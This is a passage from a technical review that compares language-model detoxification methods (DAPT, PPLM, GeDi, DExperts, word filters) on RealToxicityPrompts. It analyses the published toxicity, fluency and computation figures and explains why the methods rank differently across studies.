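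Removing one of the example's three tokens unavoidably reduces diversity, but with thousands of tokens, the loss from a word filter should be too small to notice. The increase in perplexity is more informative. The word filter raises perplexity only because the insult was a likely token, while GeDi raises it further by promoting a less likely harmless token. DExperts should fall between them, and a larger $\alpha$ would bring it closer to GeDi. The low figure for the anti-expert-only version is probably misleading, because the example leaves out the difference in style between comments and web pages.

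DAPT should have little effect on fluency, because the model still samples from its own predictions and nothing overrides them during generation. Its output may drift towards the subjects and tone of the cleanest documents, and a second model would assign such text a somewhat lower probability if it differs from ordinary web writing. Control tokens should affect fluency even less. The effect of PPLM is harder to predict because it depends on the step size. Small steps keep the output close to the base model's, while large ones can cause a sudden collapse into repetition.

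The methods differ much more in how much computation they need. DAPT and control tokens require training, but generation afterwards takes the same computation as before, apart from processing the added control token. A word filter only needs to check against a list, and vocabulary shifting only needs one addition per token.

GeDi and DExperts run extra models at every position, and parameter counts give a rough estimate of the added computation. With GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) as the base model, GeDi runs GPT-2 Medium (355 million) twice, which brings the total computation to about 1.9 times that of the base model alone. DExperts needs the same amount with two medium-sized extra models, about 1.3 times the base model's computation with two small ones, and 3 times with two large ones. It also keeps two extra models in memory, while GeDi keeps one. The relative increase shrinks as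 the base model grows. With a base model of 175 billion parameters, two medium-sized extra models would add less than half a percent.

PPLM should be by far the slowest. Its ten gradient steps per token require at least ten forward and ten backward passes through the full base model, plus another forward pass to get the final probabilities. If a backward pass takes at least as much arithmetic as a forward pass, PPLM needs more than twenty times the arithmetic of ordinary generation. A larger base model doesn't reduce this ratio, since the extra passes also go through the base model.

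PPLM also needs access to the base model's activations and gradients, which companies that offer a model only through an online service don't normally provide. GeDi and DExperts need only the base model's next-token probabilities, as long as the helper models divide text into the same tokens. Liu and colleagues could therefore apply DExperts to GPT-3 Ada without having its weights. OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so they reweighted only those.

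## Benchmark scores in the comparisons of 2020 and 2021

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues tested five detoxification methods (DAPT, control tokens, vocabulary shifting, a word filter and PPLM) on the two smaller versions of GPT-2. In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested DExperts against DAPT, PPLM and GeDi on GPT-2 Large. Both controlled comparisons took their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the output with the Perspective API. Although the models are now outdated, the scores still show how the methods ranked on the same prompts and how far a ranking can depend on settings that have little to do with the methods themselves.

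### GPT-2 Small and Medium in 2020

The table gives the full results of Gehman and colleagues. "No prompt" means the model started from an empty text. The version of DAPT trained on toxic documents is included only for reference.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, no prompt | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, no prompt | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
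|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| DAPT | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| DAPT on toxic documents | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Control tokens | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Word filter | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| PPLM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

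All the methods reduced toxicity, but DAPT and PPLM reduced it far more than the other three. On non-toxic prompts, DAPT cut the toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.23 and PPLM cut it to 0.17, while the others left it between 0.39 and 0.44. PPLM has the best score in every column, but its scores come from fewer continuations per prompt. The last part of this section shows that this difference alone could account for much of its lead.

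Maximum toxicity has a standard deviation of about 0.2 across the 77,272 non-toxic prompts, so the standard error of each average is below 0.001. Even small effects, such as the word filter's drop from 0.51 to 0.48, therefore can't be chance. But that drop helps users little, since they still have a 43% risk of seeing something toxic in 25 attempts.

DAPT's effect depended heavily on the prompt. It reduced the toxicity probability by 73% when the model wrote without a prompt, 52% on non-toxic prompts and 33% on toxic ones. Further training on clean documents evidently changed what GPT-2 writes by default more than how it responds to toxic prompts. This may be because very clean documents contain few quarrels for the model to learn from.

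Control tokens did worst on prompted text, although they needed as many documents and as much training as DAPT. The rarity of toxic documents suggests that the non-toxic marker carried little information, which could explain the result. The practical lesson for developers in 2020 was that the choice of training documents mattered more than the amount of training.

### Why banning words did so little

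The word filter didn't improve toxicity scores much, which is surprising. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers rely too much on swearwords, so a model that can't swear should get much better scores from such a classifier. The paper doesn't explain why it didn't, but its details suggest several likely causes.

Much toxic text contains no word from the list of obscenities. Given a prompt complaining about "idiots" who want to make the reader angry, a model using vocabulary shifting, which also works word by word, continued that it was time for both of them to be stabbed. The Perspective API gave this a toxicity score of 0.608, although no word in the continuation would belong on such a list.

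The filter may also have missed some forms of the banned words. GPT-2 has different tokens for the same word depending on whether a space comes before it and whether it starts with a capital letter. If Gehman and colleagues encoded only one form of each banned word, the model could still write the others.

The benchmark then magnifies whatever remains, because it looks for one toxic continuation among 25. Suppose that 10% of a prompt's continuations are toxic, and that six in ten of these depend on a listed word. If the filter removes exactly those and the model redistributes their probability evenly, the share of toxic continuations falls to

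$$\frac{0.04}{0.94} \approx 0.043$$

The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 falls much less:

$$1 - 0.90^{25} \approx 0.93 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 1 - 0.957^{25} \approx 0.66$$

So a filter that removes more than half of the toxic text can still leave two prompts in three with a toxic continuation. The redistribution is probably less favourable in practice, because when the filter blocks an obscenity, the next most likely words often include other rude words, whose probabilities then rise the most.

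Estimating from the actual scores gives a similar result. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.48 would mean that 2.6% of continuations were toxic, and a probability of 0.43 would mean 2.2%. The filter would then have prevented only about one toxic continuation in seven, and DAPT about three in five.

The filter lowered expected maximum toxicity by 0.07 on toxic prompts and by 0.03 on non-toxic ones. A likely reason is that language models tend to copy from their input, and the filter blocks obscenities that the model would otherwise repeat from a toxic prompt. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 was more likely to produce profanity when the prompt contained more of it, although the correlation was weak (0.17).

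### Prompts that defeated every method

Gehman and colleagues also found 327 prompts for which every model in the study, including the detoxified ones, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. For the five unmodified models alone, there were 1,225 such prompts.

At least one detoxification method therefore avoided a very high score on most of the hard prompts. The exact proportion is uncertain because PPLM ran on only about a tenth of the benchmark's prompts. The count of 327 either leaves out PPLM or covers only the prompts on which PPLM was tested. If it covers only those, the full benchmark would contain many more such prompts.

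Most of these prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless ones tended to end at an opening quotation mark or partway through a stock phrase. At least 10% of the 1,225 prompts came from news sites rated as unreliable or from pages linked in forums that Reddit had banned or restricted. GPT-2 was trained on similar material and may have memorised some of these passages. A method that only adjusts the model's probabilities has the most difficulty changing the output where the original model is most certain.

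The 327 prompts are further evidence that a continuation can reach a toxicity score of 0.9 without completing any banned word in a form that a word filter recognises.

### GPT-2 Large in 2021

Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 non-toxic prompts at random from the same benchmark and generated 25 continuations for each. They also reported the fluency and variety of the detoxified output, which the 2020 comparison did not. They took lower perplexity under GPT-2 XL to mean more fluent text, and higher Dist-n means less repetition.

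| Method | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.520 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 32.58 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 0.485 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 40.61 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.428 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 60.03 |
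| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 0.118 | 0.302 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 38.20 |
| DExperts, medium helpers | 0.125 | 0.307 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 32.51 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.128 | 0.314 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 32.41 |

Judged on toxicity and perplexity alone, a method is a reasonable choice only if no other method scores lower on both. Only DAPT and the three full versions of DExperts meet this condition. DAPT has the lowest perplexity of any detoxified model, and DExperts with small helper models has the lowest toxicity. DAPT beats PPLM and the non-toxic expert on both measures, and every full version of DExperts does the same against GeDi and the anti-expert-only version.

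Within the group of four, toxicity probability drops most between DAPT and DExperts with large helpers, from 0.360 to 0.128, while perplexity rises by only 1.2. Switching from large to medium helpers changes almost nothing, since 0.128 and 0.125 differ by less than the standard error of either figure. Small helpers lower the toxicity probability by about one more percentage point but add almost six points of perplexity. Small models may estimate the probability of individual words less accurately, which would make the ratio between expert and anti-expert noisier and the corrections larger.

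The methods differ little in diversity, with almost every score within 0.03 of unmodified GPT-2's. The exceptions are GeDi's Dist-1, which is higher, and the anti-expert-only version, whose Dist-3 is 0.73, compared with GPT-2's 0.85. One would expect this repetition from that version's formula, but its high perplexity shows that it also promotes words to which GPT-2 XL assigns low probability. Liu and colleagues attribute both problems to the weaker contrast between the anti-expert and a general-purpose base model.

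The table also indicates that the anti-expert, a model of toxic text, contributed much more to DExperts' reduction in toxicity than the expert, a model of non-toxic text. Generating text directly from the expert reduced toxicity only from 0.520 to 0.464, even though no annotator had called any of its training comments toxic. Subtracting the anti-expert without using the expert reduced it to 0.191. The expert's main contribution was to keep the output fluent and varied.

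DAPT cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts by 52% in the 2020 comparison, but by only 31% in 2021. Liu and colleagues followed the earlier procedure closely, choosing documents the same way and training for three passes at the same learning rate. The main difference was that their base model had six times as many parameters. A larger model may retain more of its original training when it sees the same amount of new text, though a single pair of runs can't establish that.

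#### GeDi's repetition penalty

GeDi's perplexity of 60.03 is the worst in the table, but Liu and colleagues ran GeDi with a repetition penalty of 1.2. For PPLM they list a penalty of 1, which has no effect, and they mention none for DExperts or DAPT.

The penalty comes from the original tests in *GeDi*. Krause and colleagues always chose the most likely token, which tends to end in loops without a penalty. They applied the same penalty to every model they compared. Liu and colleagues sampled their text at random, which makes loops much less likely, but they kept the recommended GeDi settings.

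The procedure first rescales the logits so that the highest is 10, and then divides the logit of every token already in the text by 1.2. If the most likely token has appeared before, its logit falls from 10 to 8.33, and its weight relative to unused tokens falls by a factor of

$$e^{10 - 8.33} \approx 5.3$$

The repetition penalty applies to "the", "of" and commas as much as to unusual nouns. Normal English constantly repeats common words and punctuation, so the penalty probably accounts for some of GeDi's high perplexity as well as its high Dist-1.

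The size of this effect is unknown, but correcting for it would have to lower GeDi's perplexity from 60 to below about 32 before DExperts with large helpers stopped beating GeDi on both measures.

Another setting may have affected the scores. Krause and colleagues noticed that their detoxification model, GeDi, sometimes stopped mid-sentence. GeDi can't classify a text as harmless with high confidence until it ends, so the method favoured early endings. They corrected this by adding a bias towards the non-toxic class, but Liu and colleagues list no such bias. If some of Liu and colleagues' GeDi continuations were cut short, they had fewer opportunities to become toxic.

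#### Methods missing from the table

Liu and colleagues didn't test a word filter, vocabulary shifting or control tokens. The two studies have only DAPT and PPLM in common, so neither compares the word filter, the 2020 method that needs the least computation, with DExperts, the best method of 2021. The missing comparison matters little to their ranking on toxicity because the gap is so wide: on prompts from the same benchmark, the word filter lowered toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.43, and DExperts lowered it from 0.52 to about 0.13. Adding a filter to DExperts or DAPT would take almost no extra computation, but neither study shows how much it would further reduce toxicity.

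### How far DExperts can be adjusted

All the DExperts results so far use a strength of $\alpha = 2$. Liu and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ from 1.0 to 2.2 on 1,000 non-toxic prompts. As $\alpha$ rose, toxicity fell steadily and perplexity increased, but the text did not suddenly break down at any point. Restricting DExperts to the base model's nucleus probably helps prevent a collapse like PPLM's.

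At $\alpha = 0$, the low end of the scale, DExperts is the base model, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.527 and a perplexity of 25.45. At $\alpha = 2$, the high end, DExperts with large helpers lowers expected maximum toxicity by 0.21, to 0.314, but raises perplexity by about seven points, to 32.41.

In one published example, the text becomes cleaner mainly because the subject changes. The prompt describes a woman who kisses a man, takes sexy pictures with him and then watches him do something. Unmodified GPT-2 continued with a sex scene. At $\alpha = 1$, the man went about his chores "like a good girlfriend should", and at $\alpha = 2$ he played drums on a rooftop.

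The methods were also not tuned equally. Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha = 2$ after looking at the trade-off curve for their own method, but they ran GeDi at its recommended settings and tuned PPLM on only twenty prompts. GeDi has a strength setting too, the exponent $\omega$. Lowering it would presumably have made the output more fluent and more toxic, and GeDi's best point might have looked better than the one in the table. A fair test would compare whole curves. DExperts leads GeDi by so much on both measures that tuning alone seems unlikely to reverse the order, but the true margin is probably smaller than the reported one.

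#### Training on 650 comments

Liu and colleagues trained the full anti-expert on about 160,000 toxic comments, more than most developers could collect for a particular kind of abuse. They therefore retrained both helper models on five smaller datasets, ranging from 40,960 to 10.24 million tokens. They saved each model five times during its single pass through the data and tested every pair on 1,000 prompts.

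The smallest set contained about 650 comments, or 0.4% of the toxic data, and training on it took about three minutes on one graphics processor. The resulting version of DExperts was about as non-toxic as GeDi, which had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.363. Training on the full data lowered the figure for DExperts to 0.314. The 650 comments therefore achieved roughly three quarters of the total reduction from the starting point of 0.527.

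That is plausible because the helper models start out as copies of GPT-2, which was already trained on a great deal of abusive text. The comments only have to make insults somewhat more likely in the anti-expert than in the expert, and DExperts then doubles the difference between the two sets of logits. Liu and colleagues reported toxicity for this test but not perplexity, so the small training sets may have made the output less fluent. The comments also came from the same collection as the full set, where toxicity is broad and overt, and subtler harmful language might need more examples.

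#### GPT-3 Ada

Liu and colleagues also applied their large helper models to GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's online service. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293, and toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111. These reductions are slightly larger than those on GPT-2 Large, even though the service returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each position.

The reported results cover only toxicity, so the effect on fluency is unknown. Ada's slightly better scores don't show that it is easier to detoxify than GPT-2, because the two models were sampled differently. Unlikely tokens were excluded by restricting the choice to 100 tokens for Ada and by nucleus sampling for GPT-2, which may have affected the result.

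### Why PPLM looked best in 2020 and nearly useless in 2021

PPLM lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.17 in the 2020 comparison, but only from 0.520 to 0.518 in the 2021 comparison. Liu and colleagues ran PPLM on only 1,000 prompts in 2021 because it was so slow, so their 0.518 has a margin of error of about 0.03. They could have missed a small improvement, but not one as large as that reported in 2020. The experiments also differed in at least five other ways.

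| Setting | Gehman and colleagues, 2020 | Liu and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) | GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) |
| Classifier | Released with PPLM | Retrained for the larger model |
| Step size | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Gradient steps per token | 10 | 10 |
| Choice of tokens | 10 most likely | Nucleus sampling, $p = 0.9$ |
| Continuations per prompt | 10 | 25 |

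#### The number of continuations

According to the caption of the 2020 results table, all the scores are based on 25 continuations, but Gehman and colleagues give 10 for PPLM in both the main text and the appendix. The baseline, which scored 0.48, therefore had two and a half times as many chances to produce something toxic as PPLM, which scored 0.17.

Unmodified GPT-2's score with 10 continuations isn't in the paper, but the score with 25 sets limits on it. Suppose first that every prompt carries the same risk. The chance that 25 continuations are all harmless is 0.52, so the chance that 10 are all harmless is $0.52^{10/25}$, and the toxicity probability would be

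$$1 - 0.52^{10/25} \approx 0.23$$

The figure is higher if some prompts are riskier than others. In the extreme case, 48% of prompts always lead to toxic text and the rest never do, so the figure stays at 0.48 regardless of the number of continuations. The true value lies between 0.23 and 0.48.

The same calculation gives the following ranges for the other results. For text generated without a prompt, it gives a single value, because there is only one starting point and therefore only one risk. The appendix lists separate scores for GPT-2 Medium, the model PPLM ran on.

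| Toxicity probability with 10 continuations | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (calculated) | 0.15 | 0.57–0.88 | 0.23–0.48 |
| GPT-2 Medium (calculated) | 0.21 | 0.53–0.85 | 0.22–0.47 |
| DAPT on GPT-2 Small (calculated) | 0.04 | 0.30–0.59 | 0.10–0.23 |
| PPLM on GPT-2 Medium (reported) | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

PPLM's scores are below the whole range for the unmodified models, so it did reduce toxicity in the 2020 comparison. However, the improvement on non-toxic prompts could be as small as 0.05, rather than the 0.31 implied by the published table. The comparison doesn't establish that PPLM outperformed DAPT, because with equal numbers of continuations, DAPT could have scored anywhere from well below PPLM to somewhat above it.

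Surana and colleagues measured a single-draw rate of 4.2% for GPT-2 Small on non-toxic prompts, which allows a narrower estimate. If the risks of individual prompts follow a beta distribution (a standard way to describe probabilities that vary) with that average, and the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 0.48, then the probability in 10 is about 0.29. PPLM's 0.17 would then be a reduction of about 40%, compared with the 65% that the table implies. This estimate is rough because the two studies selected their prompts differently.

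#### The choice of tokens

PPLM's narrower choice of tokens in 2020 might alone have made its text less toxic. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, tested how the range of token choices affects toxicity, using GPT-2 Large with 5,000 story-writing prompts and 5,000 of the most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They concluded that a wider choice leads to more toxicity on ordinary prompts, because toxic words are mostly among the unlikely ones, but to less on toxic prompts, where toxic words are among the most likely.

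The effect was small in the range that matters here. On the story prompts, average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 was 21.6 with the ten most likely tokens, 20.6 with twenty and 20.9 with forty. On toxic prompts, it fell from 49.2 to 47.0 as the choice widened from ten to forty. The passages were up to 200 tokens long, ten times the length in the other studies, so the numbers may not apply exactly to those studies. They give little reason to think that the choice of tokens explains PPLM's success in 2020, and on toxic prompts that choice may even have put PPLM at a disadvantage.

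#### Model size

Model size makes little difference to toxicity on these prompts before detoxification. Gehman and colleagues found a toxicity probability of 0.47 on non-toxic prompts for both the small and medium models. Without a prompt, the medium model's probability was higher than the small one's, at 0.45 against 0.33. Starting toxicity therefore doesn't explain why PPLM failed in 2021.

A larger model could still be harder to steer. DAPT also lost much of its effect on GPT-2 Large. Xu and colleagues ran PPLM on that model too, restricting the choice of each token to ten candidates, as in 2020. Average toxicity fell only from 21.6 to 18.7 on story prompts and from 49.2 to 46.0 on toxic ones, while their measure of diversity fell from 54 to 13 on story prompts and from 62 to 19 on toxic ones. Average toxicity is a different measure from the toxicity of the worst of several continuations,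 but these results agree with the 2021 finding that PPLM did little for GPT-2 Large.

Size can't be the only explanation, because gradient steering has worked on an even larger model. In *GeDi*, Krause and colleagues used PPLM to make GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, write more positive or more negative text. On a five-point scale, human raters gave the unmodified text 3.18 for positivity, against 3.53 when PPLM steered it upwards and 2.62 when it steered it downwards. However, they always took the most likely token. With that rule, a slight change in probabilities is enough to replace one word with another, whereas random sampling would usually hide it.

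#### The classifier and the step size

The classifier that Liu and colleagues retrained for GPT-2 Large may have been weaker than the original. If it was worse at recognising toxicity from half-finished sentences, its gradients would have pointed in less useful directions. Neither study compared two classifiers on the same model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The larger steps used in 2021 were reasonable. Krause and colleagues had tried five step sizes for GPT-2 XL and settled on 0.25, which suggests that larger models need stronger steering. But the larger steps make the poor result more surprising, since stronger steering should reduce toxicity further. One possible explanation is that large steps change the activations enough for a simple classifier to score them as non-toxic, but don't change the meaning of the text, so the output is about as toxic as before.

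The tuning was also too limited to find a good setting reliably. With only twenty prompts, a toxicity probability near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11, so a setting that reduced toxicity by ten percentage points could easily have appeared to have no effect. PPLM also did poorly in a parallel experiment on sentiment, for which Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the search. It raised the share of positive continuations on neutral prompts only from 50% to 53%, and perplexity rose from 29 to 142. They attributed the high perplexity to occasional continuations that had degenerated completely.

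#### What PPLM's own tests had shown

In their original tests of PPLM, Dathathri and colleagues used two kinds of prompt and had four volunteers label the output. One kind consisted of nonsense strings that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. PPLM reduced the share of toxic continuations of these strings from 63.6% to 4.6%.

The second kind of prompt was a single word for an ethnic or religious group, and PPLM's effect on these was much less clear. Toxicity fell from 10% to 6% for one word and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third. With 50 texts per word, the total fell from 15 toxic texts out of 150 to 10, which could easily be chance. PPLM had clearly reduced toxicity on prompts that force a model into abuse, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on non-toxic prompts, where its results had been weakest.

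The published scores can bound the effect of only one of these differences, the number of continuations. It accounts for at most 0.25 of the 0.31 by which PPLM appeared to beat unmodified GPT-2 in 2020, and for about 0.19 by the rough estimate above. The rest of the contrast between the two years must come from some combination of model size, classifier and step size, which changed together. Separating their effects would require running PPLM on both models with the same number of continuations, the same sampling rule and a step size tuned for each model.

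## Repetitions of the comparison by other researchers

Since 2021, several research groups have rerun DAPT, PPLM, GeDi or DExperts on GPT-2, usually as baselines for a new method. Their results partly match the 2021 ranking. DAPT reduced toxicity more than PPLM in both studies that ran the two, and DExperts produced the least toxic output of the older methods in both studies that compared it with others on GPT-2 Large. But GeDi reduced toxicity less than DAPT in one study, and DExperts barely reduced it in another, which used GPT-2 Small. Estimates of how much DExperts harms fluency range from very little to a great deal.

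### New runs and copied scores

Some papers copy a baseline's score from earlier work instead of measuring it. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) compares its method, UDDIA, with PPLM, DAPT, GeDi and DExperts on the 10,000 prompts from 2021. Yang and colleagues took the toxicity and perplexity figures for the four older methods from the 2021 results, so these figures add no evidence. Xu and colleagues likewise took one of their PPLM results, the one for nonsense strings that provoke racist text, from the original PPLM paper.

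In *GOODTRIEVER*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) generated new text only for DExperts. For the other methods, they scored the published continuations with a newer version of the Perspective API. The table lists the studies that generated new text with at least one of the older methods. These also include *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (Faal, Schmitt and Yu, 2022) and *DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024).

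| Study | Methods run again | Base model | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | PPLM | GPT-2 Large | 5,000 story-writing prompts and 5,000 toxic ones |
| Faal and colleagues | DAPT, PPLM, DExperts | GPT-2 Small | 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic |
| Yang and colleagues | DAPT, PPLM, DExperts | GPT-2 Large | 175 that mention a man or a woman, plus copies with the gender swapped |
| Pozzobon and colleagues | DExperts | GPT-2 Large | The 10,000 non-toxic prompts from 2021 |
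| Li and colleagues | DAPT, GeDi, DExperts | GPT-2 Large | 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic |
| Surana and colleagues | DExperts | GPT-2 Small | Part of RealToxicityPrompts and part of another collection, ToxiGen |

Yang and colleagues appear in this table because of a second, smaller experiment. They chose 175 prompts with words such as "he" or "woman" and made a copy of each with the gender changed. The copies didn't exist in 2021, so the scores must come from new text.

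Faal et al. generated 20 continuations per prompt, Pozzobon et al. and Li et al. generated the usual 25, and Xu et al. and Surana et al. generated only one. Xu et al. sampled from the ten most likely tokens, while the other groups used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9.

Every group except Surana and colleagues was also testing its own method, which it had more reason to tune than the baselines. Each of these methods came first or close to first in its group's comparison. A baseline's good scores are therefore harder to dismiss than its poor ones, which may reflect unsuitable settings.

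### The toxicity scores side by side

The next table gives toxicity probabilities for the studies that used several continuations per prompt. All columns are for non-toxic prompts except the one for Yang and colleagues, which covers their prompts about men and women.

| Method | Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Faal and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Pozzobon and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
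| Unmodified GPT-2 | 0.520 | 0.234 | 0.714 | 0.25 | 0.296 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.337 | 0.709 | – | – |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.139 | 0.526 | – | 0.104 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | – | – | – | 0.184 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.216 | 0.197 | 0.02 | 0.021 |

Only scores within the same column are comparable. On the same 10,000 prompts, unmodified GPT-2 Large scored 0.520 in 2021 and 0.25 in 2023, mainly because Jigsaw had changed the classifier in the meantime. The same thing probably happened to Faal and colleagues, who don't date their scoring. Their 0.234 for GPT-2 Small is about half of the 0.48 that Gehman and colleagues measured in 2020. Drawing 20 continuations instead of 25 could lower 0.48 to no less than

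$$1 - 0.52^{20/25} \approx 0.41$$

so the number of draws explains only a small part of the difference.

### PPLM did little in every new run

On the prompts about men and women, PPLM lowered the toxicity probability from 0.714 to 0.709, a difference of about two prompts in 350. DAPT lowered it to 0.526. Xu and colleagues also found that PPLM had only a small effect on GPT-2 Large.

The run by Faal and colleagues is more informative because it tests whether the larger base model caused PPLM's failure in 2021. They used GPT-2 Small with the published step size of 0.02 and ten gradient steps per token. They also gave PPLM as many continuations per prompt as unmodified GPT-2, which Gehman and colleagues had not done. The toxicity probability still rose from 0.234 to 0.337 on non-toxic prompts and fell only from 0.700 to 0.657 on toxic prompts, which suggests that model size was not the main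 obstacle.

This makes it more likely that the unequal number of continuations produced much of PPLM's apparent success in 2020. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Faal and colleagues trained their own classifier for PPLM, which may have been weak. They also used nucleus sampling, while Gehman and colleagues had restricted PPLM to the ten most likely tokens at each step.

PPLM did better on a second set of prompts in the same study, taken from BOLD, a collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia about people of different genders, ethnic groups and religions. PPLM lowered the toxicity probability at least slightly in all seven groups that Faal and colleagues report, but DAPT lowered it more in every group. For openings about women, the probability fell from 0.525 to 0.405 with PPLM and to 0.298 with DAPT. DAPT therefore outperformed PPLM across two model sizes and several kinds of prompt.

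### DExperts worked on GPT-2 Large but not in one run on GPT-2 Small

All three groups that ran DExperts on GPT-2 Large found a large reduction in toxicity. DExperts had less than half of DAPT's toxicity probability on the prompts about men and women, and about a fifth of it on Li and colleagues' non-toxic prompts. The two most comparable results, from Pozzobon and colleagues and from Li and colleagues, are almost identical at 0.02 and 0.021.

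Pozzobon and colleagues also show roughly how much the score depends on the software. They measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.19 for DExperts with the code released by Liu and colleagues and 0.21 with their own code, and they suspect that different versions of the underlying libraries caused the difference. A gap of 0.02 between two methods in different papers may therefore not reflect a difference between the methods. For comparison, GeDi and the anti-expert-only version of DExperts were only 0.011 apart in the 2021 table.

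In the run by Faal and colleagues, DExperts barely differed from unmodified GPT-2. On non-toxic prompts, its toxicity probability was 0.216, compared with 0.234 for GPT-2, a difference that could be due to chance with 2,000 prompts. On toxic prompts, the two standard measures gave opposite results. DExperts had a lower toxicity probability than GPT-2 (0.668 compared with 0.700) but a higher expected maximum toxicity (0.684 compared with 0.642), and the increase in expected maximum toxicity was more than five standard errors.

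Faal and colleagues don't give the strength setting $\alpha$, but a low setting probably doesn't explain the increase in toxicity, because weak steering should leave toxicity about where it was. Model size is not a good explanation either, since Surana and colleagues combined a small base model with small helper models and found no toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts. Too little training data also seems unlikely, given that 650 toxic comments were enough for a large reduction in 2021. A fault in the training or combination of the helper models would fit the numbers, although nothing in Faal and colleagues' paper confirms one. Their single result is weak evidence that DAPT is better than DExperts on small models.

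#### A toxic model as the only helper

Xu and colleagues developed a close relative of DExperts at about the same time, and it offers a separate test of the idea behind the anti-expert. They gave GPT-2 toxic prompts, collected about 130,000 of the resulting texts and trained GPT-2 Small on them. To detoxify GPT-2 Large, they took its ten most likely tokens at each position and chose among them with probabilities

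$$P'(v) \propto \exp(-z_v^{-})$$

where $z_v^{-}$ is the toxic model's logit for token $v$. The large model only selects the ten candidates. After that, the less the toxic model favours a token, the more likely the method is to choose it.

Average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 21.6 to 14.0 on story prompts and from 49.2 to 26.1 on toxic ones. PPLM reduced it much less in the same experiment. This supports the 2021 finding that a model of toxic text accounts for most of the reduction in toxicity in DExperts. Here GPT-2 itself generated the toxic text, so no one had to collect abusive comments.

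The effect on fluency is less clear. The anti-expert-only version of DExperts made text more repetitive, whereas this method raised the diversity score on story prompts from 54 to 83. But the method doesn't use the large model's ranking of the ten candidates, so it can easily choose a barely suitable word over the obvious one, which would also make text more varied. Xu and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, which might have shown whether the more varied text still made sense.

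### GeDi fell behind DAPT in one new run

In the 2021 comparison, GeDi was clearly less toxic than DAPT. Li and colleagues found the reverse on non-toxic prompts, with toxicity probabilities of 0.184 for GeDi and 0.104 for DAPT.

The newer classifier doesn't explain why GeDi did worse than DAPT in Li and colleagues' comparison. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the original 2021 continuations, GeDi was still ahead, with 0.06 against 0.09 for DAPT. Li and colleagues' DAPT text is about as toxic as the 2021 DAPT text, but their GeDi text is about three times as toxic as the 2021 GeDi text. The prompts were different, but unmodified GPT-2 and DExperts scored similarly on both sets, so the cause is probably the way Li and colleagues ran GeDi.

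Li and colleagues don't list GeDi's settings, but they may have left out the repetition penalty, which would have made it easier for the model to repeat rude words. In 2021, when GeDi ran with the penalty, its Dist-1 diversity score was higher than that of unmodified GPT-2. In the new run it was 0.579, slightly below GPT-2's 0.588. They may also have used a lower exponent $\omega$, which would have weakened the steering directly.

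The new run therefore shows that GeDi's place in the ranking depends on its settings, not that DAPT is the better method. This dependence matters to anyone who wants to use GeDi with a different model or sampling rule.

### Disagreement about the fluency of DExperts

Li and colleagues' main result for DExperts, on toxic and non-toxic prompts combined, is a toxicity probability of 0.089 and a perplexity of 74.4, compared with 0.128 and 32.4 in 2021. The scores for non-toxic prompts show that the harder prompts account for only a little of the higher perplexity. Yang and colleagues again used their prompts about men and women.

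| Output perplexity | Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Yang and colleagues | Pozzobon and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 25.45 | 24.57 | 24.66 | 24.94 |
| DAPT | 31.21 | 32.57 | – | 42.90 |
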